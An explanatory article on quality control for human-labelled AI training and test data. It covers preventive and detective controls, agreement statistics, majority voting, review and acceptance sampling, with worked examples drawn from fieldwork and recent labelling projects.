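# Preventing and detecting errors in human-labelled AI data

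## Preventive and detective controls in data collection and in labelling

Data labelling, also called annotation, means assigning categories, ratings or other judgements to items such as photographs, sentences or medical scans. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) train a model on labelled examples so that it learns to label new items in the same way, and they test a finished model by comparing its answers with labels they assume are correct. Annotators, the people who assign the labels, may be crowdworkers paid per item, employees of an annotation company, or experts such as radiologists. All of them make mistakes. A wrong label in training data gives the model a bad example to learn from, and a wrong label in test data can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong.

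Researchers who collect data in the field, by interviewing people or taking their blood pressure, have long had to deal with errors too, and they use two kinds of control. Preventive controls are meant to stop errors before anyone makes a label, and include written protocols, pilots, training and qualification tests. Detective controls find errors in labels that already exist, for example by having a second person label the same item. The main preventive document is the labelling protocol, also called instructions, guidelines or a codebook, which tells annotators what each label means and how to decide between labels. Writing a good protocol takes time, and whether it reduces errors enough to justify that time is an empirical question.

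### What counts as a labelling error

"Labelling error" can mean a label that the protocol, correctly applied, would not give, or a label that is factually wrong even though the annotator followed the protocol. Suppose that a project asks annotators to sort photographs of European birds into "robin" and "other", and that the protocol's only rule is that a bird with a red breast is a robin. An annotator who hurries and files an obvious robin under "other" makes an error in the first sense. One who files a male bullfinch under "robin" makes an error in the second, because male bullfinches also have red breasts.

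The number of errors found depends on whether labels are checked against the protocol or against the facts. Someone checking against the protocol will accept the bullfinch label, but an ornithologist will not. *Assuring Data Quality* (2023), a review article in the journal of the professional society for clinical data managers, similarly recommends that audits test both whether data conform to the source documents and whether they conform to written procedures. Some labelling tasks, such as judging whether a joke is offensive, have no outside fact to check against, so their labels can only be checked against the protocol.

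Errors also differ in whether annotators share them. Random errors, such as slips of attention, vary from one annotator to the next. A shared error is one that many annotators make on the same item for the same reason, often because the protocol has a gap or a mistake. For example, young robins are speckled brown with no red, so annotators who follow the rule above will label every one of them "other", however careful they are. A second annotator will often catch the first one's random error but will usually repeat a shared one.

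*Assuring Data Quality* gives priority in clinical trials to errors that share a cause, such as a programming fault or a single study site. Most studies need only data good enough to support the same conclusions as error-free data would, and random data-entry errors may have little or no effect on those conclusions.

### Quality assurance and quality control

Researchers took their quality terms from industry, where bodies such as the American Society for Quality and the International Organization for Standardization maintain formal definitions. Teaching on research integrity usually separates prevention from detection by when each takes place. Northern Illinois University's *Responsible Conduct of Research* (2005), online lessons for academic staff and graduate students, places quality assurance before data collection and quality control during and after it. The lessons credit this timeline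 to a 1998 article by Whitney, Lind and Wahl in *Epidemiologic Reviews* on quality in longitudinal studies. Grand Canyon University's *Laboratory Data Collection* teaches the same division for laboratory work and lists the same article as further reading.

The Illinois material holds that prevention is the cheaper course and that a thorough procedures manual is central to it. Poorly written manuals, on this account, raise the risk that nobody notices problems early. It lists six faults, and each has a plain equivalent in a labelling protocol:

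- The manual leaves unclear when and how someone will review the data, and who that person is. In a labelling project, annotators then have nobody to rule on a doubtful item, and each settles it alone.
- The list of items to collect is only partial. A label set can be incomplete in the same way, so that annotators meet items that fit none of the labels.
- The manual describes the instruments vaguely, where it should give step-by-step instructions for administering a test. "Mark toxic comments" is a vague description of this sort. A usable protocol sets out what to look for first and which consideration wins when two conflict.
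- Nobody has worked out the content of training, or a plan for retraining staff.
- Instructions for using, adjusting and calibrating equipment are obscure. For annotators the equipment is the labelling software, and a typical obscurity is whether a box around a half-hidden car should cover the visible part or the whole car.
- The project has no way to record changes in procedure. If the team redefines a label halfway through, the dataset will then hold labels made under two rules, and no one can tell which is which.

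A manual also helps detect errors, because it sets the standard that later checkers use to decide whether a label is wrong. It should specify who does the checking.

Under quality control, the same lessons list the problems that require prompt action: errors in individual data items, systematic errors, violations of the protocol, poor performance by one staff member or site, and fraud. All of these occur in labelling, where fraud takes the form of annotators clicking at random to collect the fee.

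This advice is consistent and comes from people who run fieldwork, but it doesn't include measurements of how many errors a written protocol prevents. Northern Illinois University compiled its material from existing literature in 2003 and 2004, with a grant from the US Office of Research Integrity, and it is good evidence of what trainers teach. In one case study, the university tells students that the anticipated result of quality control procedures is "a marked reduction of errors in data collection", but gives no figures. Government guidance is just as confident. The US Geological Survey (USGS) calls preventing defective data the most effective means of ensuring quality in *Quality Assurance (QA)*, a page of recommended practices, and defines quality assurance in *Quality Assurance Plans* as the use of written criteria, methods and processes. *Assuring Data Quality* also recommends more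 emphasis on preventing errors than on measuring them.

### Conflicting uses of the two terms

Quality control and quality assurance have other meanings in other fields. Strader's *Developing a Quality Control/Quality Assurance Program* describes a model from a multisite HIV prevention trial of the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) that nearly reverses the Illinois usage. In this model, quality control means the methods that standardise data collection, including the standard protocol. Quality assurance means monitoring whether staff follow the protocol, reviewing a random sample of questionnaires, and assessing whether the quality control procedures worked.

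The trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials gives a third version, in which both terms refer to checks. Quality assurance is a systematic and independent audit, and quality control is a periodic check inside each department. *Assuring Data Quality* defines quality assurance as the overall management plan and quality control as the set of measurements within it. According to the article, many industries use the terms imprecisely. According to *Survey Quality* (Hansen, Benson and colleagues, 2016), "quality assurance" is a common name in survey research for both methods that prevent problems and methods that correct them.

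Sources also classify individual measures differently. UK Data Service's *Quality* lists instrument calibration and repeated measurement under quality control, while EDI's *Quality Assurance*, from a repository for environmental data, lists calibration and replication under quality assurance. TIMSS, an international study of school mathematics and science, ran a three-year "quality assurance" programme that examined, among other things, the reliability of coding. Coders read pupils' written answers and assign each a code, which is effectively labelling, and their reliability can only be tested after they have assigned some codes.

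Annotation companies use "QA" for the stage at which a second person checks and corrects labels before delivery. Under the Illinois timing distinction, this stage is quality control, and a plainer name for it is review.

Sorting controls by function avoids these disputes, and accountants have long divided internal controls into preventive and detective ones. Preventive controls work before a label exists, while detective controls work on labels that someone has already made. Gold items, which are items with known answers, can serve either purpose. When a project tests applicants on gold items and turns away those who score badly, it prevents errors, because those applicants never label the real data. If it mixes the same items unannounced into the daily work, it detects errors that annotators are already making.

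### Controls that both detect and prevent

Monitoring and retraining can together both detect and prevent errors. Global Health Trials' *Data collection* reproduces the plan of a World Health Organization trial in which staff at many centres had to measure blood pressure in the same way. A coordinator at each centre trains the staff from a written guide and retrains them every three months. The staff also take a monthly reliability test, in which examiners use a double stethoscope so that the project can calculate how well their readings agree. The test is a detective control because it can reveal an examiner whose technique has drifted. If the examiner then relearns the technique, the test also prevents later errors.

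Other field guidance also combines checks with feedback or retraining. Teaching slides from the University of Pittsburgh recommend periodic recertification where necessary, with retraining for anyone whose performance is inadequate. In Strader's trial materials, a supervisor attends or watches on video two sessions from each group leader's first group and one from later groups, then meets the leader within a week to give feedback. The checking is heaviest at the start, when an uncorrected bad habit would affect the most sessions. *Data quality assurance, monitoring, and reporting*, a 1995 review about the centres that coordinate such studies, warns that feedback must be prompt because delay at any stage may leave problems that can no longer be corrected.

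Checks may also change behaviour even when they find no errors. *Data Quality*, guidance from the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA) for its household surveys, argues that checking work, and acting on the results where necessary, shows the survey team how much the project prioritises quality. A surveyor who expects a check has a reason to take more care. The same seems likely for annotators, though the guidance does not test this.

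In labelling, in-process monitoring means checking work while labelling continues, to improve later items. An audit checks a finished dataset, usually on a sample, to estimate or correct its errors. Many projects use "audit" for both. A partial check directly corrects few errors. A project that inspects a random tenth of its labels can expect to find and correct at most about a tenth of its errors. Any larger gain has to come from acting on the findings, such as by telling the annotator, fixing the protocol or taking someone off the task. This makes the contribution of each control hard to isolate. If errors fall in a project that inspects work, sends feedback and rewrites its guidelines in the same month, nobody can tell which of the three caused the fall.

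### A labelling project from protocol to release

The protocol's author first chooses the set of labels, defines each one, adds examples and borderline cases, and explains what to do with an item that fits none of them. A few people then pilot the protocol by labelling the same small batch and comparing results. Each disagreement points to a careless annotator, a hard item or a gap in the protocol, and the author revises the text before full labelling begins. A pilot of the bird protocol would probably have raised the question of young robins on the first day, if it had included someone who knew birds.

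Next the project trains its annotators and tests them. In field data collection, the equivalent test is interviewer certification. Strader reproduces a certification interview of ten questions, in one of which the interviewer must say what to do when a participant does not understand a question. The expected answer is to reread the question, use a scripted prompt or definition of terms if there is one, and otherwise ask the participant to answer as best they can. The form ends with a box for "areas of retraining needed", so this preventive test also helps detect gaps in training.

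The labelling software can prevent errors too. *Quality Management*, guidance for field biologists, gives the example of a mobile app with pick-lists that limit what a person can enter. A fixed menu of labels similarly prevents annotators from entering misspelt or invented labels, but it doesn't stop them from choosing the wrong one.

Once production starts, the project relies on detective controls. It may hide gold items in each annotator's queue. It may also use repeat labelling, in which several annotators label the same item independently and the project combines their labels, commonly by majority vote or by asking another person to decide. Medical studies use a hidden test similar to gold items. *Guidelines for Data Quality Assurance*, from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), suggests "blinded resubmission", in which the data centre sends a laboratory some of its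 material a second time without saying so. Comparing the two results shows whether the laboratory is consistent. A gold item is a stronger check because it shows whether a label is correct, provided the gold answer is correct.

Before delivery, a reviewer may check and correct the labels, though experimental evidence suggests that review inside annotation companies adds little. An audit of the finished dataset then estimates the residual error rate, the share of labels still wrong after all the controls. If auditors find 15 errors in 500 randomly chosen labels, the estimate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.8% to 4.9%. Correcting those 15 labels barely changes the error rate in a dataset of 100,000. The estimate also depends on the auditors' standard, so auditors who use the red-breast rule will miss the mislabelled bullfinches.

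Projects differ widely in how many of these steps they take. The table pairs the controls of fieldwork with their counterparts in labelling.

| Function | In field data collection | In labelling | Field example from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive | Written criteria, methods and processes | Labelling protocol | USGS |
| Preventive | Mock or pilot sessions | Pilot round on a small batch | Strader |
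| Preventive | Training from a written measurement guide | Training with worked examples | Global Health Trials |
| Preventive | Certification interview | Quiz or qualification test on gold items | Strader |
| Preventive | Pick-lists in a mobile app | Fixed menu of labels | *Quality Management* |
| Detective | Two examiners with a double stethoscope | Repeat labelling | Global Health Trials |
| Detective | Blinded resubmission to a laboratory | Hidden repeats and gold items | NHLBI |
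| Detective | Search for outliers and wrong species codes | Automatic search for impossible or unusual labels | *Quality Management* |
| Detective | Visitor's check of each collector's completed forms | Review before delivery | Strader |
| Detective | Review of a random sample of questionnaires | Audit of a sample of labels | Strader |
| Both | Supervision with feedback within a week | In-process monitoring with feedback | Strader |
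| Both | Recertification and retraining | Repeated qualification tests and retraining | University of Pittsburgh |

### Agreement and kappa

Projects that use repeat labelling usually report agreement, which is how often annotators give the same item the same label. The raw percentage is misleading when one label is much more common than the rest, because two people who paid no attention to the items would still coincide most of the time. Researchers therefore correct it for chance, most often with Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha. The formula for kappa is

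κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

In a hypothetical example, two annotators sort the same 100 bird photographs. Each marks 10 as robins, and they agree on 90 of the 100.

| | B: robin | B: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: robin | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A: other | 5 | 85 | 90 |
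| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Chance agreement is how often the annotators would agree if each still marked 10% of the photographs as robins but picked them at random. Both would say "robin" on 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of the photographs and "other" on 0.90 × 0.90 = 81%, so they would agree on 82%. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44. Alpha, which can also handle more than two annotators and missing labels, is 0.45 on the same table.

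The table shows why kappa is only 0.44 even though the annotators agree on 90% of the photographs. At least one annotator saw a robin in 15 photographs, but both saw one in only 5 of them. If each had marked half of the photographs as robins, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. If B had instead marked every photograph "other" without looking, A and B would still have agreed on 90 of the 100, but chance agreement would also have been 90%, and kappa would have been zero.

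Agreement statistics such as kappa do not measure correctness. If two annotators consistently apply a rule that misidentifies bullfinches by their red breasts, their kappa will be 1 even though every bullfinch label is wrong. A protocol can introduce shared errors, which raise agreement, as easily as it removes random ones. If kappa rises after a project rewrites its protocol, the annotators have become more consistent, but the project can only tell whether the labels are more accurate by comparing them with known answers.

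### The procedure behind the GAMUT benchmark

A recent Meta project combined these controls on a much harder task than sorting birds. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) describes GAMUT, a test of how complete an AI model's long answers are. It has 1,813 questions about photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses. Each question has a rubric, a checklist of facts that a full answer should contain, with about 15 checks on average. An AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, drafted the questions and rubrics, and human annotators accepted, revised or rejected the drafts. Although the annotators edited drafts as well as judging them, the controls are familiar ones.

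The project divided the work into two tasks and prepared annotators differently for each. For the questions, annotators received guidelines with the criteria for a good question and worked examples. They then completed scored gold jobs and needed 95% to move on to live work. Two annotators reviewed each question independently, a third settled disagreements, and a question advanced only if at least two accepted it. Revised questions were reviewed again. The project also audited 10% of completed jobs, accepting or rejecting them with feedback. An AI model screened for questions that could only have been asked by someone who already knew what the object was, a recurring fault in the first drafts.

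For the rubrics, a general pool of annotators could not improve on the AI drafts, so Chen and colleagues turned to a small in-house team that worked closely with them. The annotators watched a video about the task and the software, then took a ten-item quiz on the guidelines with a pass mark of 90%. Each item paired a true-or-false question with a related multiple-choice one. The annotators then worked through practice examples and attended two live 45-minute training sessions. They could reach the researchers through a chat channel throughout. Here too the project audited 10% of completed jobs and returned them with comments for revision. The annotators revised the rubrics in two rounds, with another pass of AI refinement in between.

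As entrance tests, gold jobs check whether a person can do the work, while a quiz checks whether the person has understood the guidelines. The paper does not explain its choice of test, but gold jobs suit a task with clear verdicts better than one where two experts could write different but equally sound checklists. Annotators' questions in the training sessions also exposed gaps in the protocol and prompted the researchers to clarify the guidelines.

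It is hard to say how well these controls worked. Chen and colleagues do not report how many audited jobs failed, how often the two question reviewers agreed, or what share of the finished checks is wrong. The contribution of any single control is also unknown, because many ran together and no version of the dataset was made without them. The paper counts only a few errors, which the team noticed while working through the rubrics. Some questions were ambiguous about which object they meant, and the source dataset had misidentified the subject of some photographs. The team corrected 12 examples by hand, all of which had already passed the question stage, with its gold jobs, double review and audit.

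## How labelling differs from fieldwork, and what the arithmetic of errors predicts

Labelling errors can usually be corrected later. The GAMUT team could correct its 12 faulty examples by hand because the photographs were still on file. In fieldwork, a nurse who misreads a patient's blood pressure on Tuesday cannot take Tuesday's reading again, so putting prevention first makes obvious sense. Other features of labelling, however, make prevention matter more there than in the field.

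### The item survives

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) repaired a dataset that a field team would have had to abandon. They found mistakes in 372 (62%) of 600 examples from BIRD, a collection of questions in ordinary English paired with the database queries that should answer them. One author proposed a correction for each faulty example and a second checked it, and they repeated this until the correction passed. A third author settled the only two disagreements.

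Relabelling works only if the project still has everything the annotator needs to see. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams. One had collected websites' terms of service so that crowdworkers could judge how clear they were. He could leave the web formatting code in, which made the text hard to read, or strip it out, which risked removing the bold type and font sizes that affect clarity. If a team strips the code and keeps no copy of the original pages, relabelling can't recover any formatting that was lost.

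### Several people can label the same item

A second blood pressure reading, five minutes after the first, measures a patient who has been sitting down for five minutes longer. A photograph of a robin is the same photograph for every annotator. *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, a statistical paper on human labelling, expresses this in a simple model:

Y = μ + ε

Here Y is the label that one annotator gives one item on one occasion, μ is the item's true label, and ε is the error. The classical theory of psychological testing assigns the true score to the person answering the questions, whereas *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) assigns it to the item, so every annotator is attempting the same answer and it makes sense to combine their labels. The paper also warns against treating ε as purely random, because some items are harder than others and some annotators are consistently less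 reliable.

A project can also give the same annotator the same item twice, some weeks apart, to check that person's consistency. Few projects do this. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language technology, report such a test.

### The protocol may define the truth

Many labels have no correct value until a protocol defines what to count, whereas a patient has a blood pressure whether or not anyone has written a guide to measuring it. One researcher interviewed by Harvey and colleagues had labelled trial transcripts for gender stereotyping. Lawyers and witnesses interrupt each other, so a single exchange might contain the same stereotype three times, and the team had to decide whether its protocol should count it three times or once. The team chose the larger unit of text because annotators would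 then agree more, but this lost information about repetition, which the researcher thought would affect how listeners reacted.

When a protocol defines the truth in this way, rewriting the protocol turns some correct labels into errors. A field team that switches to a better blood pressure cuff has a similar problem with its old readings, but an annotation team can relabel its old items.

Harvey and colleagues distinguish five sources of trouble in annotation and match each with remedies. Only some of them call for better instructions.

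| Source | Bird example | Suggested remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Error: the annotator did not follow the instructions | An annotator in a hurry misses a red breast | Retrain annotators, give them feedback or remove some |
| Ambiguity: the instructions do not settle the answer | A photograph shows a robin beside a sparrow, and the protocol has no rule for two birds | Improve the instructions or the set of labels |
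| Impossibility: the item does not contain the answer | The photograph is too dark to show any colour | Reprocess or remove items |
| Subjectivity: the answer depends on the annotator's values or opinions | The task is to mark the prettiest bird | Improve the instructions or the set of labels |
| Identity: the wrong kind of annotator gave the answer | An AI model answers a question about which photographs people prefer | Remove annotators who do not belong to the intended group |

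A protocol that is clear but mistaken, like the red-breast rule applied to young robins, fits none of these rows well. It is a problem of what the same paper calls validity, meaning whether a measurement is correct.

### Annotators are remote and may use AI models

In the HIV prevention trial that Strader describes, a supervisor watched group leaders at work, which few annotation projects can do. *An AI job boom?* (Yang, 2026) describes how much of the work goes to people in precarious labour markets around the world. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports from internal documents that projects to improve OpenAI's models can include more than ten thousand contractors. One person who had rated answers for several AI companies told Cox that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst answer.

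Other contractors had used a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, to do the work, and some lost their jobs for it. Mercor, a company that hires annotators for AI developers, told Cox that its contracts prohibit the practice and that it removes anyone it catches. Instructions for the people who review contractors' work ban AI-detection software as unreliable. Reviewers instead look for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of LLMs and suspiciously quick work, and they must not tell annotators which signs they noticed.

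Fast completion may be a poor sign that a crowdworker used an LLM. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had seen LLM use in their data, and 28 of the 44 named unusually fast completion as a sign. But Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, logged people's behaviour during an online survey about drones and found that the participants they suspected of using an LLM took longer than the rest, with a median of about 607 seconds against 372. The difference was not statistically significant.

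In the same experiment, apparent LLM use differed greatly between marketplaces. Xu and Malkin flagged participants who admitted using an LLM or whose copying and pasting suggested it. In the basic version of the survey, they flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk). They could not confirm individual cases. They were studying written answers, where pasting saves far more effort than on a yes/no label, so the rates for simple labelling may be lower.

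Surveys completed entirely by software seem to be much rarer. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) covers a study that found very little sign of them on most platforms. MTurk was again the exception, with 16% of its data apparently coming from bots, probably of an older, scripted kind. This is compatible with the drone survey, because people can paste chatbot text into surveys they complete themselves.

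An annotator who secretly pastes in an LLM's answer may supply a better label than they would have chosen alone. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) describes an experiment in which 165 American crowdworkers coded texts from published studies and agreed with the studies' human coders less often than LLMs did.

The greater danger is that annotators stop being independent. If three people consult the same model, they will repeat its mistakes. In the drone survey, the suspected LLM answers were more alike than the other answers were. In the basic survey, 40.8% of the MTurk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together.

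Preventing LLM use is also hard. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting for another group on MTurk, 29.4% of the responses were useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question. Keystroke records were missing for 13.7% of responses, which suggests that some participants had tampered with the page.

### When prevention is cheaper

Northern Illinois University's lessons present prevention as the cheaper option but give no costs for either option. In fieldwork the comparison hardly needs prices, because a missed reading can't be recovered at any price. A labelling project can pay to have an item labelled again, so the comparison depends on prices. If each label costs 10 cents, two extra labels per item cost 20 cents. If writing and piloting a better protocol costs $2,000 in staff time, the extra labels are cheaper for projects with fewer than 10,000 items. The protocol is cheaper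 for larger projects, because its cost stays about the same however many items they label.

The answer changes when annotators are expensive. If a radiologist charges $20 to read a scan, two extra readings cost $40 per scan, so the $2,000 protocol is cheaper after 50 scans.

Errors can also cost more the later a team finds them. A team that discovers a misunderstanding in the first batch has to redo only that batch. If a developer has already trained a model on the labels, the team may have to pay for another training run too. Misdiagnosing the cause of an error adds further expense. Harvey and colleagues cite research in which managers treated low agreement as carelessness and refused to pay large numbers of annotators. If the instructions are ambiguous, replacement annotators will disagree just as often.

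In labelling, preventing errors with a better protocol tends to be cheaper than correcting them with extra labels when the dataset is large, the annotators are expensive or the labels will be used at once. But this comparison assumes that both methods remove the same errors, and often they don't.

### What a majority vote removes

Suppose that three annotators label each item "yes" or "no", and that each is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is wrong when at least two of them are:

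3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

Repeat labelling can cut the error rate from 10% to 2.8% for less than the price of three labels per item. If the first two annotators agree, the third cannot change the result, so the project needs a third label only when they disagree. That happens on 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of items, which brings the average to 2.18 labels per item. At 10 cents a label, the $2,000 protocol then becomes cheaper than repeat labelling at about 17,000 items instead of 10,000.

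Now suppose that 4 of the 10 percentage points are shared errors. On 4% of the photographs, perhaps the young robins, every annotator is wrong. The remaining 6 points are random errors spread over the other 96% of photographs, so an annotator's error rate on those is 0.06 / 0.96 = 6.25%. The majority is wrong on all of the young robins and on about 1.1% of the rest:

0.04 + 0.96 × (3 × 0.0625² × 0.9375 + 0.0625³) ≈ 0.051

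The residual error rate is 5.1%, nearly twice as high as before, even though each annotator is exactly as accurate. More annotators barely help.

| Annotators per item | All errors random | 4 of the 10 points shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 4.2% |
| Very many | close to 0% | close to 4% |

In a project that already uses repeat labelling, a protocol is useful mainly for preventing shared errors, since voting removes most of the random ones. For example, two improvements might each remove 4 points of error from a single annotator's work. One is a training session that reduces slips of attention from 6 points to 2. The other is a new rule about young robins that makes annotators as accurate on those photographs as on the rest. With three annotators and a majority vote, the error rate is 4.1% after the training session and 1.1% after the new rule.

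Majority votes are also fragile when annotators are dishonest. Suppose one of the three annotators clicks at random, while the other two still make independent errors 10% of the time. The majority is wrong if both careful annotators err (1%), or if exactly one errs (18%) and the random clicker agrees with that one (half of the time). The total is 1% + 9% = 10%, so the three paid labels are no more accurate together than one label from a careful annotator. If the dishonest annotator always chooses the wrong answer, as one of Cox's sources sometimes tried to do, the error rate rises to 19%. And if two of the three annotators paste identical answers from the same AI model, the majority label is always the model's.

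### When review does more harm than good

Reviewers miss some errors, and they also change some labels that were right. If the starting error rate is p, the reviewer catches a share c of the errors and spoils a share s of the correct labels, the new error rate is

p(1 − c) + (1 − p)s

Suppose 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and a reviewer corrects 60% of the errors but wrongly changes 1% of the correct labels. The reviewer fixes 60 errors and creates 9 new ones, leaving 49, so the error rate falls from 10% to 4.9%.

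The same reviewer does harm if the labels are good enough to begin with. Errors fixed and errors created balance when cp = (1 − p)s, which gives

p = s / (c + s) = 0.01 / 0.61 ≈ 1.6%

Below that rate, the reviewer introduces more errors than they fix. A dataset that starts with 1% of its labels wrong has about 1.4% wrong after review. Adding more reviewers of the same quality does not solve this. A second pass lowers the error rate from 4.9% to 2.9%, but further passes only bring it closer to 1.6%.

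Shared errors weaken review just as they weaken voting. A reviewer who applies the red-breast rule will approve every young robin that an annotator has labelled "other". If the reviewer shares 4 of the 10 percentage points of error and catches 60% of the other 6, the error rate after review is 4 + 2.4 + 0.9 = 7.3%. Catch rates in practice may also be lower than 60%, since review seems to add little inside annotation companies.

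### What a sample can show

Suppose an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen labels and finds no errors. If 1% of the labels were wrong, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, finding no errors in n items puts the 95% upper limit near 3/n. Zhu and Kang used this kind of bound for an AI model that filtered their data. They checked 100 of its decisions, found none wrong, and put its error rate at no more than 3%.

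Requiring a sample of 300 items to contain no errors is a strict test. A dataset with an error rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of passing.

Small samples also give imprecise estimates of the error rate. In *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) calculated that for a batch of 1,000 items with a true error rate of 5%, a sample of 100 gives a margin of about 4 percentage points either way, and a sample of 200 gives 2.75. They recommend sampling whole sentences or images instead of single names or boxes, because the formulas assume independent errors and mistakes within one sentence or image tend to occur together.

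### Rules for accepting a batch

Many projects only need to decide whether to accept a batch or send it back, which doesn't require a precise estimate of its error rate. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used such a rule in *MultiWorldBench* when they asked people to compare AI-generated Minecraft videos. They checked a random 20% of each batch of judgements. If more than 10% of these were wrong, a different annotator relabelled the whole batch.

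The paper does not give the batch size, so suppose that it is 200. Inspectors check 40 judgements and accept the batch if they find at most 4 errors. When 15% of the batch is wrong, they should expect to find 6. But samples vary, and the binomial formula gives the chance of finding 4 or fewer as

Σ C(40, k) × 0.15ᵏ × 0.85⁴⁰⁻ᵏ for k = 0 to 4 ≈ 0.26

A batch that is well over the limit passes about a quarter of the time. The binomial formula is an approximation because it treats the batch as infinitely large. Klie and colleagues warn that it becomes unreliable when inspectors check more than about a tenth of a batch, as they do here. The exact calculation uses the hypergeometric distribution, which accounts for inspectors never checking the same item twice, but in this case it gives a similar result.

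| Share of the batch that is wrong | Chance of passing, binomial | Chance of passing, exact for a batch of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 97% |
| 10% | 63% | 63% |
| 15% | 26% | 23% |
| 20% | 8% | 6% |

The fixed percentage is a weakness of the rule, because the reliability of a sample depends mostly on how many items it contains. A project could always follow the rule and still give its smallest batches very little protection. With batches of 100, inspectors check 20 items, and a batch with 15% errors passes 38% of the time. With batches of 1,000, they check 200 items, and a batch with the same error rate passes less than 2% of the time.

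These figures also assume that inspectors never make mistakes. If they are instead only as accurate as the reviewer above, who notices 60% of errors and wrongly objects to 1% of correct labels, a batch with 15% errors will appear to have just under 10%. It will then pass about 64% of the time.

Klie and colleagues propose choosing such rules by acceptance sampling, a method from manufacturing that the US military first used to check equipment on delivery. A project team first sets four numbers: an acceptable error rate, a higher rate that should lead to rejection, and the maximum risk of a wrong decision in each case. Their strict example sets the error rates at 1% and 3%, with at most a 1% chance of rejecting a good batch and a 10% chance of accepting a bad one. A computer program then finds the smallest sample that meets these limits and the number of errors at which to reject a batch.

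The MultiWorldBench rule looks loose by this standard. With 40 items checked, the binomial formula shows that it accepts a batch with 5% errors 95% of the time, but has a 90% chance of rejecting a batch only when about 19% of the items are wrong. Checking 80 items and rejecting the batch at 8 or more errors would accept a batch with 5% errors just as often, but would accept one with 15% errors only 7% of the time.

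Acceptance sampling requires the fewest checks when inspectors look at items one by one and stop as soon as the evidence is clear. Klie and colleagues simulated this on two datasets whose error rates other researchers had already measured. In CoNLL-2003, a collection of news text with the names marked, 6.4% of sentences contained an error. Under the strict settings, a single fixed sample needed 585 sentences, while checking one at a time needed about 92 on average. For the IMDB film reviews, where 2% of the labels were wrong, the number fell less, from 682 to about 462. That error rate lies between the 1% set for acceptance and the 3% set for rejection, so inspectors take longer to decide, and their decisions vary from sample to sample. Estimating the error rate to within one percentage point would have taken at least 803 checks for CoNLL-2003 and 992 for IMDB. A team that only needs to accept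 or reject a dataset can avoid much of this work, but it won't have an error rate to publish.

### Why training data tolerates random errors better than shared ones

The harm from the errors that remain depends on how a developer uses the data. Suppose that annotators get each yes/no label wrong with probability η, whatever the item, and that a model trained on the labels has a true error rate of R. The model disagrees with a label when exactly one of the two is wrong, so the rate of disagreement is

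R(1 − η) + η(1 − R) = η + (1 − 2η)R

If η is 10%, a model with a true error rate of 5% disagrees with 14% of the labels, and a model with a true error rate of 8% disagrees with 16.4%. The better model still fits the faulty labels better, so a training procedure that selects the best fit will tend to find the right model, given enough data. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) surveys the theory behind this result, which holds as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong. However, the label errors shrink the gap between the two models from 3 percentage points to 2.4, so it takes more examples to tell them apart.

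When annotators share an error, a less accurate model can score higher than a more accurate one. If 4% of the photographs show young robins and annotators label all of them "other", a model that recognises every robin will fail to match 4% of the labels, while a model that has learned the annotators' mistake will match them all. Training will favour the second model, and a larger dataset made under the same protocol will strengthen this effect.

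Some experiments support this. *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (2025) cites a 2022 result in which test accuracy fell by up to about 20% when 20% of labels were wrong and the errors tended to turn one class into another particular class. Robust models can tolerate errors spread evenly over the classes. Random slips are probably also easier to repair than errors on items people find hard, according to *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025).

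Random errors sometimes do more harm than shared ones. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested models that learn from graded judgements of how much better one answer is than another. When the researchers shifted the training grades systematically, performance on clean data hardly changed, whereas random errors made it steadily worse. A consistent shift may leave most of the order among the grades intact, so the model can still learn which answers people prefer. The harm from a shared error thus depends on whether it distorts what the model has to learn.

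Random errors also do harm. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem and a program rewards it if its answer matches the answer key. If the key is wrong, the program rewards wrong answers and withholds the reward from right ones. Zhu and Kang rechecked the data from one of the earlier studies that had suggested models could learn well this way even when every answer in the key was wrong. They found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. After removing those, they trained a model on mathematics problems with different shares of wrong answers. Accuracy fell by 1.5% when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8% when all of them were. When they replaced every answer with a random number, the model became worse than it had been before training.

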